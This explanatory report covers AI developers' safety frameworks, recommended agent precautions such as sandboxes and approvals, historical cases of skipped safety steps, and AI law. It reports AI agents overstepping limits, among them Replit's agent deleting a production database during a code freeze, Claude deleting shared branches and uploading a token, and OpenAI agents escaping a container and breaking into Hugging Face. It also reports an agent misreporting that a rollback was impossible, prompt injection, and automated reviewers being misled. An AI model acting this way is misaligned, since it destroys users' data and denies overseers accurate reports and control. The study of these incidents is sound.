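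### What a promise is worth if the company can rewrite it

A clear advantage of openly revising a protocol over secretly breaching it is that people can respond. Customers can move to another supplier, employees can object or leave, and legislators can decide that voluntary promises are not enough. If Anthropic had left the promise to pause in its policy while privately planning to ignore it, these groups would have relied on a protection that did not exist.

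The advantage of revising a rule over breaking it is that revision informs outsiders of the change. It doesn't make the model safer, since a model without a safeguard is equally dangerous either way. Revision is worse in one respect, because it removes the standard that outsiders could still use to judge the company after a breach. The company can then do what the old text ruled out while complying with its policy, and rivals can cite the new text as normal practice.

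The two-firm example shows how the freedom to revise a promise weakens it. Suppose that a firm would lose 3 in trust by breaking a promise, but only 0.5 by revising it beforehand. If the firm can gain 1 by dropping its protocol, it will revise the promise rather than break it, and come out 0.5 ahead. The promise therefore keeps the firm to its protocol only when the gain from dropping the protocol is less than 0.5, the smaller of the two losses.

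Rewriting its protocol takes Anthropic some effort. Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for version 3.0, and the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. By 8 July 2026 it had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth numbered update in under five months. A waiting period of several months, or a rule that changes don't apply to models already in training, would make it harder to rewrite a promise just before it mattered.

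Companies bind themselves in advance because they expect to be under pressure later and trust their present judgement more, but they also know less now than they will then. A fair test of a revision is therefore whether the company has learned something about the danger or the safeguards, or has only found the promise burdensome. Version 3.0 passes this test only in part. Anthropic had learned from experience which goals its staff could achieve, but it already knew that rivals might race ahead, since the people who designed these policies had discussed it in 2023. Anthropic did make the change before it had said that any model required the stronger safeguards, which is better than waiting until the last moment.

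Outsiders can apply this test only if companies explain their changes. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, found that some commitments had become weaker between versions without clear justification. They point out that when a company publishes no log of changes, readers can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible adaptation or a retreat from the commitment. Anthropic does much better, because it lists its changes and usually gives reasons.

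The same study offers evidence against the claim that competition makes stronger promises impossible. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%. Each of those practices came from a company that had committed to it while competing with the others. The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and adopting all the practices would be harder than adopting any one. Still, a company that says competition prevents it from adopting a particular measure should explain why a rival could promise it.

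### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can withhold a model despite competition. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and for telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making it persist when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement by withholding it. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after OpenAI's announcement.

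The decision weakens the competition argument but doesn't refute it. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it was only postponing an upgrade. Customers also don't want a model that exceeds its authority and misreports its work, so caution was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. After the attack on Hugging Face, another incident would have been unusually damaging. In the two-firm example, these pressures could easily have raised the penalty for dropping a safeguard above 1. They would be weaker for a danger that customers could not see, such as a model's ability to help with weapons.

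CBS News does not report that the Preparedness Framework required the decision. OpenAI may have used its own judgement, which would show that a company can be careful without a binding promise. Anthropic did something similar when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, months after removing its general promise to pause. But outsiders cannot tell from a voluntary decision like this what the company will do next time.

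OpenAI had already accepted other delays. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the GPT-6.1 announcement, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

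OpenAI still thinks that acting alone puts a developer at a disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December. The company reportedly wants developers to agree on limits that none would pass without showing that its safeguards work. Such an agreement is a better response to the competition argument than lowering one company's standards, because it would change what each developer can expect from the others. The proposal does not yet specify the first limit or how a developer would show its readiness to pass it.

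## Ignoring the precautions recommended for someone else's model

Most projects that use AI build on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. These projects have no safety framework of their own, but the developer usually publishes precautions for using the model, and many users skip them. The precautions matter most for agents that run code or operate a computer, because an agent can delete files or send data to outsiders before anyone checks its work.

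### What developers recommend

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for programmers who let Claude control a screen, mouse and keyboard, suggests running Claude in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) or a container (a sealed-off space for running programs), with as few privileges as possible. It also suggests keeping passwords and other sensitive data away from the model, limiting it to approved websites, and asking a person to confirm actions with real consequences. OpenAI gives similar advice for its own models and also recommends limiting steps, time or cost. It tells programmers to check the result instead of relying on the model's final message.

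OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has some of these precautions built in. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can change files only in the current project and has no network access. It has to ask the user before going beyond these limits. OpenAI also advises users to save versions of their code often, so that they can undo an agent's changes in small steps. Saved code can't restore a deleted database, so a project with live data also needs backups.

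Each precaution leaves some dangers to the others:

| Precaution | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Damage to the rest of the computer | Damage to outside services the agent can log in to |
| Least access | What the agent can read, change or leak | Misuse of the access it still has |
| Human approval | Dangerous actions that the person notices | Actions that the person approves without reading |
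| Backups | Permanent loss of data | Leaks, and the time it takes to restore the data |
| Separate production system | Damage to the live system during development | Faults that reach customers in a later release |

Clear instructions can't replace these precautions. Anthropic warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds on a webpage or in an image, even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Attackers exploit this by planting such commands, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic scans for planted commands automatically but says the other precautions remain important.

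### Which precautions are contract terms

Most of these precautions are advice. Anthropic asks programmers to "consider" its computer-use precautions. OpenAI labels the Codex setting that turns off both the sandbox and approvals "not recommended", but still provides it. Someone who uses that setting goes against OpenAI's advice but doesn't necessarily break a contract.

The contracts mostly set broader duties. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated 13 November 2026), users of its "dots" and related agent features are responsible for what the agents do and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". The terms don't require any particular precaution, but a user who gave an agent unsupervised control of a payroll system would have trouble arguing that they had complied.

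The same terms require customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models to follow the technical documentation. This could make some of the advice binding, at least where OpenAI words it as an instruction, though presumably not where OpenAI only recommends something. OpenAI also promises to cover these customers against certain claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. The promise doesn't cover the cost of a deleted database.

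Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has firmer requirements for some uses. It requires human review of high-risk advice in fields such as medicine. If equipment could injure people, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it, and the limits on its speed, force or temperature must not depend on the model's output. The policy also forbids users from intentionally bypassing product guardrails without permission, though choosing a permission setting that Anthropic offers probably doesn't count as bypassing one. Anthropic can suspend or end the access of users who break the policy.

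### Why people approve nearly everything

Approval requests interrupt work, and most concern harmless actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 720 went beyond the sandbox and would normally have needed a person's approval. An automated reviewer refused 7. If all its decisions were correct, a person would have had to read about 100 requests for each one worth refusing.

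Users respond by approving without reading or by reducing the number of requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users give Codex full access or write standing permissions that cover almost any program. Anthropic sees the same behaviour among users of its coding agent, who accepted 93% of permission requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

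A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99%. Anthropic got better evidence by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

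The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative. The fall during sessions still looks like fatigue, although testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

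People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about the software's design, not its safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. A project could therefore ask for approval less often and get more scrutiny each time.

### Letting software approve actions

Anthropic has an automated reviewer similar to OpenAI's auto-review, and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. It is a useful safeguard for a team that would otherwise approve everything. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers' judgement would have added very little, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed.

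However, the comparison is with people who were barely reading. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For instance, a user who asks Claude to tidy up some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history.

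Results also differ between products. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's automated reviewer on, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer on. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, so the gap may have changed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers sometimes misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

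### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-industry forum SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a "code freeze", meaning the agent should make no more changes, but on about the ninth day it deleted his production database. The Greek Courier (2025) reported that the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

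The main missing precaution was a barrier between development and production. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete live data. If the agent had been working on a copy, it could have destroyed only the copy, even if it ignored the freeze.

Lemkin got the data back. The agent's output had indicated that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible, but he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, so it makes sense to practise restoring a backup before giving an agent access to the original.

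Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and it worked on better rollbacks and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. NDTV reported that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

Replit introduced automatic separation only after the deletion, so Lemkin doesn't seem to have switched off a protection he had been given. He could have kept real records out of an experiment, but Replit was better placed to prevent the loss, because separation that is on by default also protects customers who never read the documentation.

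### Incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's own engineers have had similar trouble with Claude. One user asked it to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. Claude deleted branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A confirmation step before anything irreversible, or an account that couldn't delete shared branches, would have prevented this. In another incident, Claude uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, which it could not have done if the token had been out of its reach.

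Anthropic doesn't report how much damage these incidents did or whether it recovered the branches, so they are less well documented than Replit's. It did use them in designing its automated reviewer, which later stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of processors. These incidents happened at the company that makes Claude, which suggests that knowing a model well is a poor substitute for limiting what it can access.

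### The same agent in two places

Suppose a team uses a coding agent for 1,000 tasks, each with 12 approval requests that take 15 seconds to answer. Answering them all takes 50 hours, which costs $5,000 at $100 an hour. Suppose also that the agent tries to run two destructive commands during those tasks, and the team notices 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did.

A destructive command would cost only the $50 needed to restart the task if the agent worked in a disposable container with no credentials, but it would do $500,000 of damage if the agent had access to the production system.

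| | Disposable container | Production access |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage without approvals | $100 | $1,000,000 |
| Damage that approvals prevent on average | $14 | $136,000 |
| Cost of approvals | $5,000 | $5,000 |

In the container, approvals would cost the team $5,000 and save $14, so dropping them is reasonable. With production access, approvals are well worth their cost, even though the team gives them little attention. With these figures, they save more than they cost once a destructive command would do more than about $18,000 of damage.

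Approvals alone still protect the production system poorly, because they leave $864,000 of expected damage. Limiting the agent's access would protect it far better. The team could give the agent a copy of the database without customers' details, then have a person review the finished change and apply it to the real database. Tested backups would also help. If they cut the damage from each harmful command to $10,000, hurried approvals would prevent only $2,720 of damage and no longer justify their $5,000 cost. A careful reviewer who caught 90% of the harmful commands would prevent $18,000, which would justify the work even if it took twice as long. This calculation works only if the agent has no confidential data to expose, because backups can't undo a leak.

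The case for dropping approvals in the container also depends on whether the container is as isolated as the team thinks. OpenAI advises against giving a container access to personal files, credentials or the controls of the container software, and recommends limiting internet access to the sites a task needs. Keeping all credentials out is difficult because the agent may need a key to reach the model. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal Codex's credentials from inside a container, so it recommends running Codex there without its usual restrictions only when the user trusts the code.

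Containers are also not perfect barriers. OpenAI's agents escaped from a more elaborate container in July 2026, during tests for which the company had removed safeguards. An escape seems much less likely during ordinary programming, but a team that sets agents to work on hacking tasks shouldn't assume its losses will be limited to $50.

Someone should also review the agent's code before it leaves the container and goes into a product, as OpenAI advises, because a fault that was harmless in the container could do damage once customers use it. If somebody adds a production password to the container to fix a task that failed for lack of access, the team needs to restore the approvals.

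## Departures that succeeded, and what accident cases cannot show

Some teams drop part of an established procedure and get better results. NASA cut a series of test flights from its Moon programme, and the developers of the COVID-19 vaccines began some stages of work before earlier ones had finished. Governments rarely order inquiries into successes, so people who learn about skipped steps from accident reports will tend to overestimate how dangerous skipping is.

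### Apollo: testing the whole rocket at once

The Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon, had three stages that fired one after another. In 1963 NASA planned to fly it first with a working first stage and dummy upper stages, then add a working second stage on the next flight. Wernher von Braun's team had learned from earlier rockets to change only one major thing between flights.

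George Mueller, who took charge of NASA's crewed programme that September, abandoned the plan within two months. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) told NASA's centres that the first Saturn V should fly with every stage working and a complete spacecraft on top, an approach that became known as "all-up" testing.

The main reasons were that Congress was pressing for cuts and NASA had to reach the Moon by the end of the decade. Mueller also had an engineering argument, which von Braun recounts in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. Water ballast takes up less room than the same weight of liquid hydrogen, so a rocket with water in place of its upper stages would be much shorter than the real one and would behave differently in the air. The early flights would have tested a rocket that NASA never meant to use. Engineers could make the shape realistic by filling the dummy stages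 with liquid hydrogen, but then they might as well use working stages that burned it.

The argument did not settle the matter, and NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023), a history of the rocket, describes a furious debate in Huntsville. Mueller had seen all-up testing work on military missiles, but one of these, Minuteman, used solid fuel and was much simpler than Saturn. Neither Mueller nor his opponents could prove whether the first flight would succeed. The Los Angeles Times (2015) quotes Ernst Stuhlinger, one of von Braun's colleagues, recalling that Mueller won them over with a psychological argument, not a technical one.

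Mueller kept the ground tests. Each first-stage engine ran for an average of 650 seconds on a test stand before a launch, although it would burn for only about 150 seconds in flight. Engineers tested parts in somewhat harsher conditions than they expected and built a simulator to run the rocket's main systems together. In June 1967, after a contractor found flaws in the welds of a later second stage, NASA took apart the rocket it had assembled for the first flight and found similar flaws. A countdown rehearsal planned for about a week took three weeks. The rocket flew without a crew in November 1967, ten months later than Mueller had scheduled, and the flight, Apollo 4, went almost perfectly.

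### The faults of the second flight

Apollo 6, in April 1968, also flew without a crew and went much worse. Near the end of the first stage's burn, the rocket shook lengthwise about five times a second, which engineers call pogo. Two of the second stage's five engines then shut down early, and the third stage later failed to restart. Von Braun said a crew would have survived, while NASA's *50 Years Ago* says they could have been injured.

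The engine failures came from a fuel line with a flexible section, or bellows. In ground tests, the very cold fuel had made frost and liquid air form around the bellows, which damped its vibration. Neither could form in the vacuum of space. According to NASA, engineers then tested eight lines in a vacuum chamber, and all eight broke. In flight, a broken line stopped one second-stage engine. The signal to close that engine's oxygen valve went to its neighbour by mistake and stopped that one too. The same weakness disabled the third stage.

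Before the flights, engineers had multiplied the reliabilities of the individual parts and required a total above 99%. That total was only as accurate as the part tests it was based on, and the frost had made those tests misleading for every engine of this type. As with Ariane 5, the equipment had passed a test under conditions that differed from those in flight.

Mueller's departure probably didn't delay the discovery. Under the old plan, the second stage wouldn't have fired until the second flight, and the third stage would have fired even later. Step-by-step testing would have made the cause easier to isolate, but engineers were able to find it from the measurements Apollo 6 sent back.

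Putting a crew on the next rocket was arguably the bigger risk. Mueller's 1963 directive called for two successful flights before a crewed one, and Apollo 6, the second flight, was hardly a success. In November 1967 NASA had planned three uncrewed flights. But on 27 April 1968, 23 days after Apollo 6, NASA's administrator approved a plan to put a crew on the third Saturn V, with the option of flying it uncrewed.

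NASA's justification was that it had found the causes and could test the repairs. Engineers removed the bellows and used helium to cushion the flow of oxygen to the first-stage engines, then checked both changes in ground firings that August. Dieter Grau, who headed quality control in Huntsville, was still uneasy and got permission to inspect the whole rocket again. His staff found many small mistakes. NASA handled these problems much better than it later handled the shuttle's damaged O-rings.

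Apollo 8 flew around the Moon in December 1968. The Saturn V made 13 flights, and none ended in the loss of the rocket. Von Braun thought that without all-up testing NASA could not have landed people on the Moon as early as 1969. But by the same calculation as for the shuttle, 13 flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of up to 21%, so the Saturn V's record can't show that Mueller's gamble was safe. It also doesn't justify everything NASA did in a hurry, since three Apollo astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967.

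### COVID-19 vaccines: removing the waiting

Developers normally test a vaccine on a few people, then hundreds, then thousands. Between these phases they analyse results, raise money and plan the next trial. They usually wait for good results before making large quantities, which they might otherwise have to throw away.

In 2020 developers overlapped these stages. Pfizer and BioNTech ran the second and third phases as one trial, which began in July and grew to more than 43,000 people. Governments paid for development or ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so factories could start early.

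| Usual practice | What changed in 2020 | Main risk of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Finish one trial phase before starting the next | Phases overlapped | More volunteers might receive a poor vaccine |
| Make large quantities after the trials succeed | Production began during the trials | Companies and governments might pay for useless doses |
| Follow volunteers for at least six months before full US approval | Emergency use could begin after about two months | Doctors might learn of later side effects only after release |

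Early production put money at risk, and some of it was lost, as when Merck abandoned both of its vaccines in January 2021. But unused doses of a failed vaccine harm nobody, so producing early saved months without making the successful vaccines any less safe.

The shorter follow-up left regulators knowing less. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted developers to have followed at least half the volunteers for two months after their last dose, because serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked but did not apply for authorisation until 20 November, when it had the safety data. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December.

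Waiting longer would have revealed some late side effects but few rare ones. About half the volunteers received the vaccine. If it caused a reaction in 1 person in 100,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among 20,000 vaccinated people would be about 18%, however long the trial lasted. Finding such reactions requires many more people, which is why health agencies kept monitoring after release. In 2021 they found that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines sometimes caused heart inflammation, mostly in young men. Delay also risked many lives, since COVID-19 was killing about 3,000 people a day in the United States in January 2021.

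### The Cutter vaccine: a good design and bad batches

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine also reached the public quickly, in 1955. It contained poliovirus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. More than 400,000 children had received it in a trial, many more than took part in any COVID-19 vaccine trial, and the US government licensed it on the day the researchers announced the results.

One of the manufacturers, Cutter Laboratories in California, then sold batches that still contained live virus. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that 120,000 children received them, 200 became permanently disabled and 10 died. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* also reports 10 deaths, but says that 164 people were paralysed and 220,000 were infected. If both reviews are right, the 220,000 must include people who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

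The trial could not have revealed this fault, because it used vaccine made by other companies. Cutter's batches had passed the required safety tests, but those tests were too weak. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book on the case, Treanor (2006) adds that the manufacturers did not fully understand the process for killing the virus.

A contaminated batch of vaccine can pass its safety test by chance. Suppose a batch contains one live virus particle per litre on average, and the laboratory tests half a litre. The sample will contain no live virus about 61% of the time, yet 500 litres of the vaccine would contain about 500 live particles. If a company made ten such batches, the probability that at least one would fail is about 99%. A failed batch is therefore a warning that the batches that passed may also contain live virus. In 1955 manufacturers did not have to tell the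 government about failed batches, and Cutter had found live virus in several of its own and discarded them.

Checks on the product worked much better in 2021, when Johnson & Johnson found that workers at a Baltimore factory had contaminated a batch of its COVID-19 vaccine with ingredients from another company's product. The batch, enough for up to 15 million doses, never reached the public.

The successful projects dropped or overlapped early steps but kept a later check that could still stop them. If the first all-up Saturn V had exploded, NASA would have lost a rocket and perhaps the race to the Moon, but no crew. If Pfizer's trial had failed, the doses would have stayed in storage. Cutter's vaccine had no further check between the safety test and the children who received it. A team that wants to skip a step should ask which later check would catch the same fault, and whether it would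 catch it before anyone outside the project could be hurt.

### Why accident cases mislead

Apollo and Cutter are famous because of how they turned out, so the contrast between them suggests what to look for but can't prove that it made the difference. Collections of accidents have the same weakness. Suppose 10 of 1,000 projects end in an accident, and 8 of those 10 had skipped a safety step. Whether projects that skipped a step had accidents more often depends on how many of the other 990 had skipped one too.

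| Projects that skipped a step | Accident rate after skipping | Accident rate without skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | 8 in 800, or 1% | 2 in 200, or 1% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 8 in 200, or 4% | 2 in 800, or 0.25% |

Skipping a step makes no difference to the risk in the first row and goes with a sixteenfold increase in the second. An investigator who saw only the ten accidents could not tell these situations apart. The investigator would also need to know how often teams skipped the step without harm, which is usually hard to find out because those teams have little reason to record it. At Macondo, most operators would not have run the cement log at that stage either, so many wells must have gone without one and not blown out.

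Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. In a 1991 study, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in descriptions of real cases where a patient was harmed. Some read a version that differed only in how bad the injury was. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

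An investigator also works backwards from a known fault and can pick out the omitted step that would have caught it, whereas the team had to choose beforehand among many checks for many possible faults. The right choice therefore looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, though this doesn't excuse a team that ignored a specific warning, as OceanGate did.

Accident cases are still good evidence of how harm happens. The Ariane 5 inquiry showed that the omitted test would have caught the fault, and successful launches elsewhere don't change that finding. But another team can't use the accident to estimate how likely its own omitted test would be to find a problem. That requires comparing projects that skipped steps with similar projects that didn't, including those where nothing went wrong. The hospital studies of surgical checklists and central lines made this comparison, but few other fields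 have.

### NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions

NASA's cheap, uncrewed science missions of the 1990s come fairly close to such a comparison. In 1992 its administrator, Daniel Goldin, began a policy called "faster, better, cheaper", under which small teams built simpler spacecraft on tight budgets and schedules. Ward (2010) counts 16 missions in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, ten of which succeeded. Nine of the first ten were successes, but four of the five in 1999 failed.

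Ward, a US Air Force officer who favours the approach, thinks success per dollar is a better measure than success per attempt. All 16 missions together cost less than Cassini, a single mission to Saturn. Pathfinder, which put a rover on Mars in 1997, cost a fifteenth as much as the Viking missions of the 1970s. However, Ward chose two very expensive missions for comparison, and a small spacecraft cannot do everything Cassini did.

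He also argues that a faulty method would have produced failures throughout the programme, not a cluster at the end. But each mission may have cut a little more than the last. If every mission had the same 6 in 16 chance of failing, the first ten would have gone that well only about 6% of the time, so the later missions were fairly likely riskier. *Failure Analysis*, in Dr. Dobb's, reports a review team's finding that NASA had left too little margin when it fixed the schedule, budget, scientific goals and launch vehicle for two Mars missions lost in 1999, so risk was the only thing that could vary.

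Dillon and Madsen's *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects* (2015) examined all of NASA's uncrewed missions launched from 1974 to 2007 and found that the "faster, better, cheaper" ones produced more scientific publications per dollar than the others. It did not recalculate the success rates, so it doesn't show that these missions were more reliable than people thought. The finding suggests that NASA got good value despite the failures and may have been wrong to treat the policy as a failed experiment.

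Later evidence suggests that cutting a mission's budget stops helping at some point. Ari Koeppel and Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, analysed 90 NASA missions launched since 1994. Pyati reports in *University-Led NASA Missions Produce High Impact, Cost-Effective Science* that missions that cost under $100 million typically failed, and those that cost between $250 million and $750 million produced the most influential science per dollar. This doesn't contradict Dillon and Madsen, because the analysis covered a different group of missions and used a stricter measure, counting only papers with at least 100 citations.

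The reason for a failure also matters. Elizabeth Frank, a planetary scientist, told Aerospace America that when a programme willing to take risks fails, it should be because it was "pushing the edge of technical capability". One of the lost Mars spacecraft failed because two teams used different units of measurement. A basic check would have caught the error, and skipping it had no scientific benefit.

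Success per dollar is a reasonable measure when the only losses from a failure are the money and the spacecraft. A developer whose failed experiment could injure outsiders can't use that measure to justify skipping safeguards, because the harm does not appear in its budget.

### How often AI companies kept their White House commitments

Researchers have compared how well AI companies kept their voluntary commitments, but not how much harm resulted. In 2023, 15 companies made eight such commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies.

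A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They disagreed on 117, often because the commitments were vague, and the whole team settled those by discussion.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 73% to 83% | OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%) |
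| 50% to 67% | Amazon and Meta (67%), IBM (53%), Nvidia and Salesforce (50%) |
| 37% to 43% | Cohere (43%), Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (37%) |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was about 53%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. Companies did worst on protecting their models' files from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual company scores they describe fit only 17%.

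The 53% average is not the share of promises that companies kept. A company that protected its files well but said nothing about it scored zero, although companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Some companies lost points for security although they largely don't develop models, and others gained points for promises that did not apply to them. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that made neither received full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

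The scores therefore measure publicly visible compliance. Wang and colleagues did not count accidents or misuse, so their study can't show whether companies that ignored a commitment did more harm than those that kept it. OpenAI scored highest, and its agents broke into Hugging Face about a year and a half after the scoring period ended. That doesn't show the commitments were useless, because a company with more capable models has more ways to cause harm. A useful comparison would have to adjust for this difference and would require records of the safety steps each developer took for each model, including the models that caused no trouble.

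## What the law says about departing from a published framework

Since January 2026, a large AI developer that departs from its own published framework may be breaking California law. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union has stricter rules that include an approved way to do less. All three give developers considerable freedom to choose their own tests and thresholds, so a developer's legal duties depend partly on what it has written in its framework.

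### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A hospital that builds a tool on Claude is not covered, because it did not train the model.

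California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The bill text, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

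A developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new model, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*. A large developer must include a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework. A system card can serve as this report. Large developers also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months.

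Developers can revise their frameworks without anyone's approval and use the new rules immediately. They must review the frameworks at least once a year, which the law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes as an annual update. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. A developer could therefore relax a requirement, release a model and explain the change up to 30 days after making it. The revision would not excuse a breach of the old text, though the public might have trouble working out which text applied on a given day.

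SB 53 has no waiver procedure. If a framework lets a named officer grant exceptions under stated conditions, a developer that relies on an exception granted this way still complies with it. Without such a clause, a manager's signed permission to skip a required test would probably be no defence.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. A developer can be fined for failing to follow its framework even if nobody was hurt. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

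### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York. As in California, large developers must publish a framework and comply with it.

The amendment brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that legislators adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York is stricter about serious incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

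The amendment also removed a rule that would have mattered more for skipped steps. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer could have followed a weak framework exactly and still broken the law. In the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators still say they hope developers will take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but this is a statement of intent, and the duties that follow are mostly about transparency.

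### The EU's rules and its route to a reduced assessment

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a general-purpose model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

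The Act states these duties broadly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show that its own methods are adequate.

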